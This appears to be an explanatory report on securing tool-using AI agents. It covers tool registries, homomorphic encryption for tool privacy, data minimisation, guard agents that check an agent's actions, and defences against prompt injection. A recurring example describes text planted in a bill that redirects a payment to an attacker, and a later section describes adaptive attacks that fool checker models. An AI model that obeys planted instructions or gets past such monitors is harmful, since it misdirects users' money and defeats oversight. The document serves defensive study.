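There is some evidence that public registries have done very little to check submitted servers. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a test server to three popular registries, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, and all three accepted it. However, the server was harmless and documented as such, so a careful reviewer might have accepted it too. Users can't be relied on to spot malicious servers either. When Song and colleagues showed 20 people a mock registry with four malicious servers and eight harmless ones, the participants consistently struggled to identify the malicious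 ones.

Even a correct identity check can go out of date. Li and Gao studied 67,057 servers across six registries and found 1,379 dead links. In 212 cases, the GitHub account behind the link no longer existed, so anyone could register its name and take over the listing. An operator would have to repeat its ownership checks to prevent this.

### Tools that change after approval

A scan describes a tool as it was when scanned, and the tool may change later. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the full public MCP registry in August 2026, including 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server had moved to a different host under the same name.

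Most of these changes may be ordinary maintenance, since they include rewritten descriptions and switches between hosting companies, which honest providers also make. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding, but only 56% of the scanner alarms Kraishan checked by hand were correct, so this is weak evidence of bad intent. The figures also leave out changes to the tools themselves, because the registry does not record tool definitions.

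*MCP-38* (2026) reports that current MCP clients, the programs that connect an agent to its tools, don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) explains that a client might not ask for approval again if the tool's name and version number stay the same. It proposes tying tool definitions to OAuth, a common authorisation standard.

Kraishan recommends pinning, in which the client keeps the version that the user approved. If the bank runs a tool on its own computers, it can keep a copy of the code it vetted and refuse updates until it has scanned them. This doesn't work for a tool that runs on the provider's computers, because the provider can replace the code without changing the description.

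## Can encryption keep user data private from tools?

When a tool runs on its provider's computers, the developer can't check what the provider does with the data it receives. For instance, the outside service that extracts the amount from the electricity bill could store the customer's personal details, and a scan of the tool's description wouldn't reveal this.

An agent normally reaches a tool over an encrypted connection, which keeps out eavesdroppers on the network. But the tool decrypts the data on arrival, so the tool's provider can still read it. Homomorphic encryption lets a tool compute on data without decrypting it. The user sends encrypted numbers, the tool calculates with them, and only the user can decrypt the result.

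### Adding two numbers without reading them

One of the simpler schemes is Paillier encryption, which dates from 1999. Suppose a customer wants an outside tool to add 4 and 3 without its provider learning either number. With a toy key, it works like this:

1. Keys. The customer picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, n = 35, along with a second number, g = 36.
2. Encryption. To encrypt a number m, the customer picks a random number r and computes gᵐ × rⁿ modulo n², which means the remainder after dividing by 35² = 1,225. With r = 2, the number 4 becomes 88. With r = 3, the number 3 becomes 642.
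3. Computation. The tool multiplies 88 by 642 to get 56,496, which leaves a remainder of 146 when divided by 1,225.
4. Decryption. From the secret primes, the customer works out the number 12, the lowest common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1, and the number 3, because 12 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. Raising 146 to the power of 12 modulo 1,225 gives 491. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 14. Finally, 14 × 3 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 35.

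Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the original ones because g⁴ × g³ = g⁷. The random numbers make the same amount look different each time it is encrypted. With r = 3 instead of 2, for instance, 4 becomes 1,062. Without them, the provider could encrypt every likely amount itself and look for a match.

Anyone can work out that 35 is 5 × 7, so the toy key protects nothing. It also can't represent €84.20, because that is 8,420 cents and the key only handles numbers up to 34. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits.

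Paillier encryption can't multiply two encrypted numbers. The survey *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) calls schemes like this partially homomorphic because they support only one type of operation. Somewhat homomorphic schemes allow a limited number of operations, and fully homomorphic schemes allow any number of additions and multiplications.

Running an AI model on encrypted data takes a great many additions and multiplications. Models also use functions that can't be built exactly from these operations, so developers have to replace or approximate them. The survey gives the example of THE-X, which replaces one standard function in a language model with a simpler one and approximates two others. A provider therefore can't add homomorphic encryption to an existing tool without changing the model.

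### Who learns what in PrivacyAsst

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyAsst*, apply homomorphic encryption to a whole agent. Their example is HuggingGPT, an agent in which ChatGPT plans the work and calls AI models on the Hugging Face platform to carry it out. There are three parties: the user, the company that runs the LLM, and the company that runs the tools. A request goes through these steps:

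1. The user splits the request into a public query, such as "classify this image", and a private input, the image itself.
2. The user's computer encrypts the image with a secret key that never leaves it.
3. The LLM reads the query, plans the task, chooses a tool and passes it the encrypted image.
4. The tool runs an encrypted version of its model on the image and returns an encrypted result.
5. The LLM inserts the encrypted result into its reply, and the user decrypts it.

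Neither the LLM company nor the tool company can read the image or the result. The LLM company still learns who the user is and what they want done, because the query stays in plain text. The tool company learns the task but not who asked for it.

The design uses one encryption scheme for whole numbers (BFV) and another for decimals (CKKS). The tool provider trains its model in the usual way and only changes how the model runs. However, only the provider can build this encrypted version. Zhang and colleagues consider the method suitable for calculation, counting and classification.

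Zhang and colleagues report that the agent still uses its tools accurately. But the encrypted example in their published code classifies handwritten digits, which is far easier than reading a bill. In a sample log from that code, a single request took about 28 seconds. There is no matching run without encryption, so it's unclear how much of the delay encryption causes.

In the same log, the LLM can't read the encrypted result, so it gives the user the name of an encrypted file as the image's classification. This is fine if the user only wants to decrypt one answer, but agents usually need to read each result to choose their next call. An orchestrator that received the electricity bill in encrypted form couldn't tell whether it was a bill, let alone whether the customer had already paid it.

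### Hiding the real input among forgeries

Many tools, including most that generate or edit images, can't compute on encrypted data. For these tools, Zhang and colleagues propose sending the real input unencrypted, mixed in with fake inputs.

Suppose a user wants a tool to change the eye colour in a portrait. The user asks the agent for nine forged portraits. An image generator creates them with random attributes such as age group, hair colour and skin colour. It encrypts them for the user, so the LLM company can't see which portraits are fake when it passes them on. The user adds the real portrait, shuffles all ten and sends them to the editing tool. The tool edits all ten, and the user keeps the edited version of the real portrait.

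A provider guessing at random would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the real portrait. The design also aims for t-closeness, which limits what the provider can infer about the user without identifying the real portrait. If every brown-eyed person in the set were male, anyone who knew that the user had brown eyes would also learn the user's gender. Under t-closeness, the mix of sensitive attributes in any such group can differ from the mix in the whole set by at most a threshold t.

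Hiding the real portrait among forgeries is much weaker than encryption because the provider still receives the real portrait. The tool also has to do ten times the work. The forgeries have to look real, but the published code generates them with Stable Diffusion v1-5, whose documentation warns that it may not generate faces properly. A provider might therefore be able to spot the genuine photograph.

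Both designs assume that the companies are honest but curious, meaning that they carry out requests correctly but try to learn what they can. The designs also assume that no two parties, including different AI models, share information. That is a strong assumption when one platform hosts both the image generator and the editing tool, as Hugging Face does in the example. The platform could identify the real portrait by comparing the nine it generated with the ten it later received.

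The published code is a demonstration and isn't safe to use. To encrypt the forgeries, the user and the image generator agree on a key through Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard method, but the code uses the prime 23. This leaves at most 22 possible keys, so the LLM company could try them all. A larger prime would fix this without changing the design.

### What the bank has to read

Encryption could hide the €84.20 from a tool that adds up the customer's bills for the year, but it can't hide the recipient's account number from the bank, which needs to know where to send the money. Forgeries wouldn't help either, since the customer doesn't want to make nine extra payments.

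Encryption also does not stop a hijacked payment. If planted text makes the agent use the attacker's account number, the agent will encrypt that number just as it would the right one, and the money will go to the attacker even if nobody outside the bank reads the payment details. Encryption protects confidentiality, but other defences are needed to protect integrity.

Homomorphic encryption lets a dishonest tool change numbers it can't read. In the toy example, the tool could multiply 88 by an encrypted 3 without being asked to add anything, and the customer would decrypt a 7 instead of a 4. Anyone can make an encrypted 3, because encrypting needs only the public key. Zhang and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that tools follow instructions, but that assumption doesn't hold for a provider engaged in tool poisoning.

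### Encrypting data before the agent gets it

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assumes, more pessimistically, that an attacker could control everything the model writes, and it leaves the encryption to ordinary code that the model can't influence. The paper argues that an agent with private data and a way to contact outsiders can leak the data by mistake, even without an attacker. In a regulated industry, one such mistake may break the law, so the paper considers a low average leak rate insufficient.

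AgentCrypt has three levels, and the first provides no protection. At the second, every cell in a database has a policy that determines who may read it, and the tool that fetches data encrypts each cell before any agent receives it. The system uses identity-based encryption, in which a plain string such as an email address or a job role can be a public key. A key manager gives the matching private key to the people in that role.

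Karthikeyan and colleagues illustrate this with a manager, Alice, who is entitled to know the salary of an employee called Aron. The agent confuses him with Aaron, who has a different manager, and fetches Aaron's salary instead. The tool encrypted that salary for Aaron's manager, so Alice can't decrypt it, and the agent fails at its task without disclosing the salary.

Encryption also protects data that passes through several agents. If one agent requests a customer's credit score from another and three more relay the answer, those three handle only an encrypted score.

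AgentCrypt's third level lets the agent calculate with private data. A wrapper of ordinary code then encrypts the answer so that only people entitled to see every input can read it. This is stricter than checking only whether the user may see the answer. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but if she recognises which one she received, she learns whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. Under AgentCrypt's rule, she can't decrypt the answer because it depends on Charlie's salary.

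The rule also blocks a lot of harmless analysis. For example, only someone entitled to see every salary in a department could read the department's average. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore allow exceptions for approved tools that compute a particular statistic and come with their own access policy. Someone has to decide which statistics are safe, because some, such as an average over two people, are not.

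In the standard version of the third level, the agent reads the raw data and the wrapper encrypts only the answer, without homomorphic encryption. If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company may receive the raw data too. Developers can prevent this by adding fully homomorphic encryption, which requires more computation.

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested AgentCrypt on 914 scenarios, including impersonation and prompt injection. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of them, and privacy held in all 914. The design guarantees privacy for correctly tagged data, so the privacy result only confirms that the code applied its policies. It doesn't measure privacy for data with a wrong or missing policy. The 84% mostly depends on how well the model chose what to fetch, so it doesn't measure how much encryption reduces accuracy.

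Much of the work is administrative. The bank would have to assign a policy to every cell and keep the policies up to date when people change jobs. It would also have to guard the key manager's master key closely, because anyone who has it can produce every private key.

AgentCrypt could partly protect the bank's customers from the attack in which an agent emails their transactions to a stranger. If the agent has no private key, the stranger receives a list they can't read. But a customer's own assistant has to decrypt the list to answer questions about it, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant after that can steal the decrypted list. Preventing this requires limits on where decrypted data may go, which confidentiality labels are meant to provide.

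### Auditing calls in private

Security checks can expose data too. Suppose the bank pays an outside company to check each tool call before it runs. To judge whether a payment is what the customer asked for, the company needs the customer's request, the payment details and what the agent has read so far, which may be more than any single tool receives. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes SealCall, a system that performs part of the check on encrypted data.

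In SealCall, a program that the user trusts, called the controller, holds the secret key. Before each call, the controller condenses the request, the proposed call and the relevant history into a vector (a list of numbers) and encrypts it. The auditor has encrypted vectors that represent known unsafe calls. It computes how similar the new vector is to each of them and sends back the encrypted scores. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if any score exceeds a threshold.

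The similarity calculation suits homomorphic encryption because it consists of multiplications and additions. If the new call had the vector (0.6, 0.8) and an unsafe example had (0.8, 0.6), their similarity would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the controller would block the call. Real vectors are much longer, and one version that Luo and colleagues measured used 256 numbers.

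The encryption scheme, CKKS, gives slightly inexact results, which could change the decision when a score is near the threshold. Luo and colleagues compared 760 decisions with and without encryption and found no differences. With 256 numbers per vector and 16 unsafe examples, each encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average, so scoring would take about 1.8 seconds in a workflow of ten calls. That is a small delay for a payment, although a useful auditor would probably need more than 16 examples.

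The audit's accuracy is a bigger concern. SealCall had an average F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 tool calls from public records of agent runs. F1 combines the share of unsafe calls a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 84%, SealCall would miss about one unsafe call in six, and about one alarm in six would be false. Since encryption didn't change any decisions, the errors come from the vectors and the way SealCall compares them.

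SealCall checks the payment before the bank receives it, so it could stop the redirected €84.20, which encrypting the data sent to a tool could not do. The redirection would still be hard to detect because the account number legitimately comes from the bill, so the vector has to preserve some sign that this number is wrong.

Luo and colleagues assume that the auditor may try to learn the customer's data but still does its job. A dishonest auditor couldn't read the data, but it could let unsafe calls through by returning low scores for everything. The controller also has to read all the data in plain text, so a user with no trusted place to run the controller gains little.

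### Sending less data

A simpler way to keep data from a tool is not to send it. *ToolMinimize* (2026) uses the term over-sharing for tool calls that include sensitive data the tool doesn't need. In one example, a tool that needs a location and a date instead receives the name of a cancer treatment centre, which could let the tool's operator guess the user's illness.

ToolMinimize is a program that intercepts each call an agent makes to a tool. It looks for sensitive data in the arguments and calculates the privacy risk, based on how sensitive the data are, how far the user trusts the tool and whether the tool needs the argument. It then rewrites the call to include only what is necessary. In the bill example, it could remove the customer's name, address and account number before the bill goes to the service that extracts the amount.

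Telling the model to respect privacy works less well. In the study that motivated ToolMinimize, between 36% and 76% of calls leaked sensitive data despite a privacy instruction in the prompt. The proposed explanation, that models learn to be helpful by including all the context they have, is plausible, but a high leak rate doesn't establish the cause.

Users seem to accept having some of their data removed. *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, 2025) describes a similar filter for chatbots, which runs on the user's side and rewrites prompts to remove personal details that don't belong in them. About 76% of participants preferred the rewritten prompts to the originals. The study concerned conversations, and people may be less forgiving if a missing detail makes a payment fail.

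Zhang and colleagues object that masking private data fails when the task itself needs the data. They are right, but encryption has a similar limit, because it works only if the tool can do its job without reading them. Which method is better depends on the tool:

| Tool | Encrypting the data | Sending less |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a year of bills | Hides every amount | Removes names and addresses, but the amounts stay readable |
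| Extracts the amount from a bill | Needs an encrypted model that can read documents | Removes personal details and leaves the rest of the bill readable |
| Makes the payment | Can't hide the recipient or amount from the bank | Removes everything except the payment details |

For the first tool, the customer could do even better by adding up the bills on their own computer. Running a tool locally gives the same privacy as homomorphic encryption with less trouble, so encryption is worth using mainly when the provider has something the user lacks, such as a private model or an auditor's collection of unsafe calls.

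For most of today's tools, sending less data is more practical than encrypting it because it doesn't require the provider's cooperation. However, it protects data less reliably. Properly implemented encryption is computationally infeasible to break, but a filter leaks any sensitive argument it wrongly lets through. The filter also has to read everything it removes, as does a guard agent such as *PriGuardAgent*, which combines data minimisation with checks for personal data and legal compliance. If another company runs the filter, that company receives the unfiltered data instead of the tool provider.

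## Can one agent check another by running code?

Encrypting data or sending less of it doesn't stop an agent from taking an action it shouldn't. A developer can try to catch such actions with a guard agent, a second agent that checks the first one's actions against stated rules. But the guard is also a language model, so it may misread a rule or make an unauthorised exception. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the guard write a short program for each check. Ordinary code runs the program, and the result determines whether the action goes ahead.

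### From a written rule to a verdict

Their main example is EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing code to search ten databases. The hospital wants physicians, nurses and general administrators to see different data, but EHRAgent has no access controls of its own. Suppose an administrator, who may see billing records but not laboratory data, asks for a patient's laboratory results. GuardAgent then works through these steps:

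1. Inputs. GuardAgent receives the hospital's access rules, a description of EHRAgent, the administrator's role and question, and EHRAgent's log. The log contains its reasoning, the code it wrote and the answer it found.
2. Retrieval. GuardAgent searches its memory for the past case most similar to this one and adds it to the prompt as an example. It measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another.
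3. Plan. The model identifies the task as access control, finds the user's role and copies out the databases and columns that role may use. It then lists the ones EHRAgent's code used, and calls for a program to compare the two lists.
4. Code. The model writes the program in Python. The program passes both lists to a ready-made function called CheckAccess.
5. Execution. Python runs the program. CheckAccess looks for each database that EHRAgent used in the administrator's permitted list, and the laboratory database isn't there.
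6. Verdict. GuardAgent denies access, names the forbidden database and withholds the answer. If everything had been on the permitted list, it would have passed the answer on.

EHRAgent has already searched the laboratory database by the time GuardAgent denies access. This is acceptable if the only harm is showing the answer to the wrong person, but a bank can't undo the €84.20 payment by withholding a confirmation message. It would have to hold each payment until the guard had finished checking it. The study's second agent, SeeAct, operates websites. It is closer to this arrangement because GuardAgent judges the next click or text entry that SeeAct proposes.

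GuardAgent can protect a different agent without extra training. The developer writes new rules and a new description, supplies a few worked examples and adds any functions the checks require. For example, a bank could add a function that checks whether a payment's recipient is on a list of approved accounts.

### Two tests without an attacker

Xiang and colleagues built a test for each agent. EICU-AC has 316 hospital cases, of which 162 break the access rules. ChatGPT proposed who should have access to what, and medical experts checked its suggestions. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks, each with an invented user profile, and 100 of the tasks break one of six rules. One rule forbids a user without a driving licence from renting a car.

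In both tests, the violations come from users who ask for something their role or profile doesn't allow. Neither test includes an attacker who plants text to mislead the agent or the guard. The tests therefore measure how well GuardAgent enforces rules, which is only part of what a defence against prompt injection has to do.

The table compares GuardAgent with two simpler methods. In the first, the developer puts the rules in the agent's own prompt. In the second, a separate model reads the same material as GuardAgent but gives a verdict without writing code. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Xiang and colleagues report for GPT-4.

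| Test | Method | Accuracy | Violations caught | Caught and fully explained | Permitted cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EICU-AC | Rules in the agent's prompt | 81.0% | 147 of 162 | 81 of 162 | 45 of 154 |
| EICU-AC | Separate model, no code | 97.5% | 162 of 162 | 110 of 162 | 8 of 154 |
| EICU-AC | GuardAgent | 98.7% | 158 of 162 | 158 of 162 | 0 of 154 |
| Mind2Web-SC | Rules in the agent's prompt | 77.5% | 58 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
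| Mind2Web-SC | Separate model, no code | 82.5% | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Mind2Web-SC | GuardAgent | 90.0% | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

GuardAgent let 4 violations through in the hospital test and 20 in the web test. Its recall, the share of violations it caught, was therefore 97.5% and 80.0%.

The separate model caught every violation on EICU-AC, while GuardAgent missed some. But it named all the forbidden databases and columns for only 67.9% of the violations, compared with 97.5% for GuardAgent. A hospital reviewing a denial or granting the missing permission would often have the wrong information. The incomplete explanations also suggest that the model sometimes reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. For instance, several databases have a column with the same name, and an administrator may be allowed to read it in one database but not in another. The model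 confused these columns, while GuardAgent's program listed each database's columns separately.

Code seems to help less on EICU-AC when the model is better. With Llama 3.3, the newest model in the study, the separate model was 98.4% accurate there and GuardAgent 99.1%. The gap remained large on Mind2Web-SC, where the separate model caught 63 violations and GuardAgent caught 94. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so it isn't clear how much of this advantage would remain with current models.

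When its own prompt contained the rules, EHRAgent with GPT-4 gave a correct answer in only 3.2% of the permitted cases, probably because the extra instructions interfered with its main task. LlamaGuard, a conventional content filter, caught only 3.1% of the hospital violations, because it screens for harmful language and a request for laboratory results contains none.

Xiang and colleagues report that GuardAgent left the agents' performance on permitted tasks intact with every model they tried. This is consistent with their results for GPT-4 but not with those for Llama 3.3, where the reported accuracy and recall imply that GuardAgent blocked 8 of the 100 permitted web actions.

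### What running the code makes certain

Given the same two lists, CheckAccess always returns the same verdict, regardless of how the request is worded. This prevents a mistake that the separate model made in one of the published cases. A nurse's question required the diagnosis database, which nurses may not use, and the model added that database to the nurse's permitted list.

But in GuardAgent, too, a model writes both lists. It copies the permissions from the hospital's rules into each new program and works out from the log which databases EHRAgent used. If it leaves the laboratory database off the second list, CheckAccess will correctly find nothing wrong with the list it receives, and the administrator will get the results.

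GuardAgent can try up to three times to repair a program that crashes. To study the repairs, Xiang and colleagues removed the ready-made functions and the stored examples. Of the 316 programs GPT-4 then wrote for EICU-AC, 29 failed to run, and GuardAgent repaired 9 of them. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 90.8%. When a program crashes, a developer can block the action until someone has looked at it, but a program with a logical error, such as a wrong list, can run without any warning.

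Most of the errors that Xiang and colleagues explain seem to come from the translation. In a smaller test, GuardAgent applied four made-up rules to 80 quiz questions and gave the wrong risk level for six. In all six, it missed a rule that applied to the question. On Mind2Web-SC with GPT-4, it did worst on a rule about searching for films, music and videos. The rule covered a wide range of tasks, and GuardAgent failed to match some detailed requests to it.

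The rules can also be wrong. The instructions printed for Mind2Web-SC state that an unvaccinated user cannot book a flight, but the condition next to this rule requires the user to be unvaccinated to book. A program that applied the condition would always turn away vaccinated users and let unvaccinated ones book. GuardAgent performed well on this rule, so the condition may be a misprint, or the model may have followed the sentence and ignored the condition.

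Better examples don't seem to solve the translation problem. When GuardAgent used the least similar cases in its memory instead of the most similar ones, recall on Mind2Web-SC fell only from 80% to 79%. Reported accuracy fell further, from 90% to 84%, but that drop is inconsistent with the figures for recall and false alarms. A developer can reduce the problem by giving the model less to translate. The hospital could store its permissions in a table that CheckAccess reads directly, and the bank's runtime already has the recipient's account number in the payment call's arguments. With enough of these changes, the guard becomes an access rule written before the task runs and hardly needs a model.

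### Checkers that judge without writing code

Some rules can't be checked by comparing two lists. If a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, no simple function can determine whether a particular payment is what the customer wanted. Ji and colleagues describe three checkers that rely on a model's behaviour or judgement instead of a program written for the case. They tested all three on agents that used GPT-4o.

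LlamaFirewall, a collection of defences from Meta, includes an alignment check that prompts a model to reason step by step about whether the agent's behaviour still serves the user's request. The check reduced the average attack success rate from 15.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo, but only from 31.0% to 13.7% on Agent Security Bench. In one failure, a user had asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and the hijacked agent tried to create an account. The checking model judged that this didn't directly match the request, but then generated a reason why an account might be useful and approved the action. GuardAgent avoids this sort of reasoning at the final step by using ready-made functions, although a model could still make a similar mistake when it prepares the lists.

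Task Shield first has a model list the tasks in the user's request. For each tool call, other models then extract any instructions from the tool's result and judge whether the user's tasks require them. In the bill example, reading the file and paying the electricity company serve the request, but an instruction to make a second transfer does not. When Task Shield finds something that doesn't fit, it prompts the agent to correct its action instead of stopping the task, so false alarms do much less harm. Ji and colleagues found that Task Shield raised many false alarms, yet the agent completed 83.5% of its AgentDojo tasks, compared with 80.4% without the defence. (The difference is three tasks out of 97, so it may be due to chance.) The disadvantage is the extra model calls, which raised average token use, a measure of how much text the models process, from about 8,000 to about 500,000.

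MELON compares tool calls instead of asking a model for a verdict. It runs a second copy of the agent that receives the same tool results but a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If both copies propose similar tool calls, the calls probably come from the tool results and not from the user. Suppose text in a bill tells the agent to send money to an attacker. The user's request isn't in the second copy's prompt, so if that copy proposes the same transfer, MELON treats this as a sign of injection. Average attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 72.1% of its tasks.

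This method would probably not detect a forged bill, because the second copy would have no instructions to follow. It may also raise false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a to-do list, because both copies could then propose the same legitimate calls.

### From individual programs to weighted rules

Some later guard agents keep GuardAgent's idea of checking rules with code, but prepare the rules in advance. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts with long policy documents, such as a company handbook. GPT-4o extracts individual rules and writes them in a formal logic that can express the order of events. It then splits vague rules into parts that a program can check and merges duplicates, and human experts may correct the result. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by the action they govern, so a proposed payment triggers only the rules about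 payments.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent has to establish the facts that each relevant rule depends on. It can search the agent's history, put a yes-or-no question to a model or call an outside content filter. It then writes code to verify each rule. So far this resembles GuardAgent, but a broken rule doesn't automatically block the action. Each rule r has a weight θᵣ, which the system learns from examples of safe and unsafe actions, and ShieldAgent gives every possible situation μ a probability:

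P(μ) = (1/Z) × exp(the sum of θᵣ over all the rules that μ satisfies)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent takes the probability of the situation with the action and subtracts the probability of the same situation without it. It allows the action if the difference is at least ε, a threshold the user sets.

Suppose the bank has two rules for payments. The first requires an approved recipient, with a weight of 2, and the second sets a daily limit, with a weight of 1. The assistant proposes a payment within the limit to an unapproved account. Paying satisfies only the second rule, which gives exp(1) ≈ 2.7. Not paying satisfies both, which gives exp(3) ≈ 20.1. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.12 for paying and 0.88 for not paying. The difference is −0.76, which is below a threshold of −0.1, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment.

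If the rule about recipients had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be about −0.05, and ShieldAgent would allow the same payment. Chen and colleagues use weights because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many legitimate actions. This is sensible when rules are unreliable, but it means ShieldAgent can allow an action even after the code correctly detects a violation. A bank that never wants to pay unapproved accounts would need to treat that rule separately.

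Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of a web agent that included successful attacks. It judged 90.4% of the runs correctly when the attack came through the agent's memory or knowledge base, and 91.7% when it came through a web page. GuardAgent judged 81.4% and 84.8% of the same runs correctly. Unlike GuardAgent's own tests, these involved an attacker, but the attacks targeted the web agent, so they don't show how well either guard would resist an attack aimed at it. ShieldAgent is the newer system, and its developers ran the comparison, though one of them, Bo Li, also worked on GuardAgent.

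Judging a recorded run is also easier than keeping a live agent within the rules. On GitLab, a site for software projects, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% when ShieldAgent checked the web agent step by step and gave it feedback. This was the best result of any method tested, but about half of the completed tasks still broke a rule.

Delay is another obstacle to checking every action. ShieldAgent took just over 30 seconds per run and GuardAgent about a minute. A customer might wait that long for a large payment, but probably not for every file the assistant opens.

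### Training a small model to check each call

A guard that doesn't write and run code for every check can be much faster. The title of the February 2025 AGrail paper describes its method as "adaptive safety detection". *StepGuard* includes AGrail and GuardAgent among the guards that consider tool descriptions and the agent's earlier steps, whereas older filters judge a single message.

StepGuard (August 2026) is a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that judges whether a proposed tool call is safe before the runtime executes it. Its input is the user's request, the tool descriptions, the earlier steps and the proposed call.

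Its training data come in matched groups. A generator writes an agent run with one unsafe step, then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it finds a safe way to continue. Because the earlier steps are identical, the model has to learn what makes the action itself unsafe. The generator also writes harmless runs with the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to flag every payment.

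After the first stage of training, StepGuard was too strict. It classified 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage repeatedly measures both accuracies and gives more weight to whichever is lower. This brought accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe cases and 78.4% on safe ones. Compared with standard training, the balanced version raised utility on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, while attack success rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. For a bank that rarely faces attacks, this is probably a good trade-off.

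Without a guard, the same agent had an attack success rate of 25.1% and a utility of 89.7% on AgentDojo, so StepGuard prevented most attacks without measurably reducing utility. AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and less predictable, was harder. StepGuard reduced attack success there from 21.2% to 9.3%, but utility also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and checks made up about 7% of the time spent on a task.

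StepGuard's verdict is a model's prediction, so it lacks the certainty that GuardAgent gets from running a fixed function. The paper states that StepGuard offers no formal guarantee, and its tests don't include attackers who adapt to the guard.

### Misleading the checker

A model that checks an agent may have to read text from the same sources as the agent, so an attacker can try to mislead both. This risk remains when the checking model writes code. GuardAgent's model reads the protected agent's log before it writes a program, so planted text that reaches the log could affect the lists the model writes. Developers should run these programs in isolation, because a misled model could write a harmful one.

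Ji and colleagues tested this risk by adapting an attack to the models inside Task Shield and MELON. On AgentDojo, the attack's success rate rose from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON. These rates are far below the original attack's success rate against GPT-4o with no defence. But Ji and colleagues adjusted the attack only slightly and didn't optimise it, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

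A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10% of attacks fool an agent, and its checker misses 10% of the resulting actions. If the errors are independent, 1% of attacks succeed. If the checker misses every attack that fools the agent, 10% succeed, the same as with no checker. Xiang and colleagues expect GuardAgent to run on the same powerful model as the agent it protects, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A different model might help, though two models with similar training may still share weaknesses.

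A developer can also limit what the checker reads. If it sees only the customer's request and the proposed payment, text planted in the bill can reach it only through the payment's arguments. But the customer never named an account, so this checker can't tell whether the €84.20 is going to the electricity company. To find out, it needs either a trusted record of the company's account number or the bill itself, which contains the attacker's text.

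## Can a model learn to ignore instructions hidden in tool results?

Text planted in the bill can mislead a checker that reads it, just as it can mislead the agent. A developer can also try to make the agent less likely to follow planted text, and recent models are much better at resisting it. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The rest of the card shows that the risk depends heavily on the setting.

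Developers can mark outside text in the prompt, filter it before the agent reads it, or train the model to disregard instructions in it.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes the prompt so that the model can tell which text came from outside. In the bill example, the runtime could put a marker before and after the bill's text and tell the model to treat everything in between as data. It could also insert a special character between all the words of the bill, so that the marking runs through the text. The model can still read the account number and amount.

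An attacker who knows the markers could imitate them, so some versions make them hard to guess. Ji and colleagues describe one that generates new delimiters each time and another, FATH, that wraps text from each source in hash-based tags. Another approach puts the outside text in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in a later one, because models are more sensitive to recent text.

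These markers are still text in the model's input. They make the model more likely to treat the bill as data but, unlike a parameterised query, can't guarantee that it will. DefensiveTokens goes a little further by having the model's provider add special tokens (units of text) to the model's vocabulary and optimise them for security, without changing the model's other parameters. Ji and colleagues describe the result as comparable to training the model itself.

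### Filtering tool results

A filter checks each tool result before it reaches the agent. If it finds something suspicious, it either stops the task or removes that part. PromptGuard, from Meta, and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. PromptArmor instead uses a general language model to check whether the text contains an injection, which avoids training a classifier but adds a model call for each result.

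Small classifiers tend to react to individual words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes how words such as "ignore" or "cancel" can set off false alarms in harmless text. For example, an electricity bill might include a note telling customers to ignore a reminder if they have already paid. The developers of the PIGuard classifier, first released as InjecGuard, collected 339 such harmless texts in a test called NotInject. They also generated harmless training examples around the words that caused false alarms, so that the classifier would learn to judge a text by its purpose.

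Hashmi and colleagues found that training on such examples greatly reduces false alarms. Their detector, trained on two collections of attacks, flagged 65.2% of the harmless NotInject texts. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged 0.6%, and its F1 score on one of the attack collections fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. However, the new training examples came from the same collection as the test texts, so the detector may still raise many false alarms on other kinds of harmless text.

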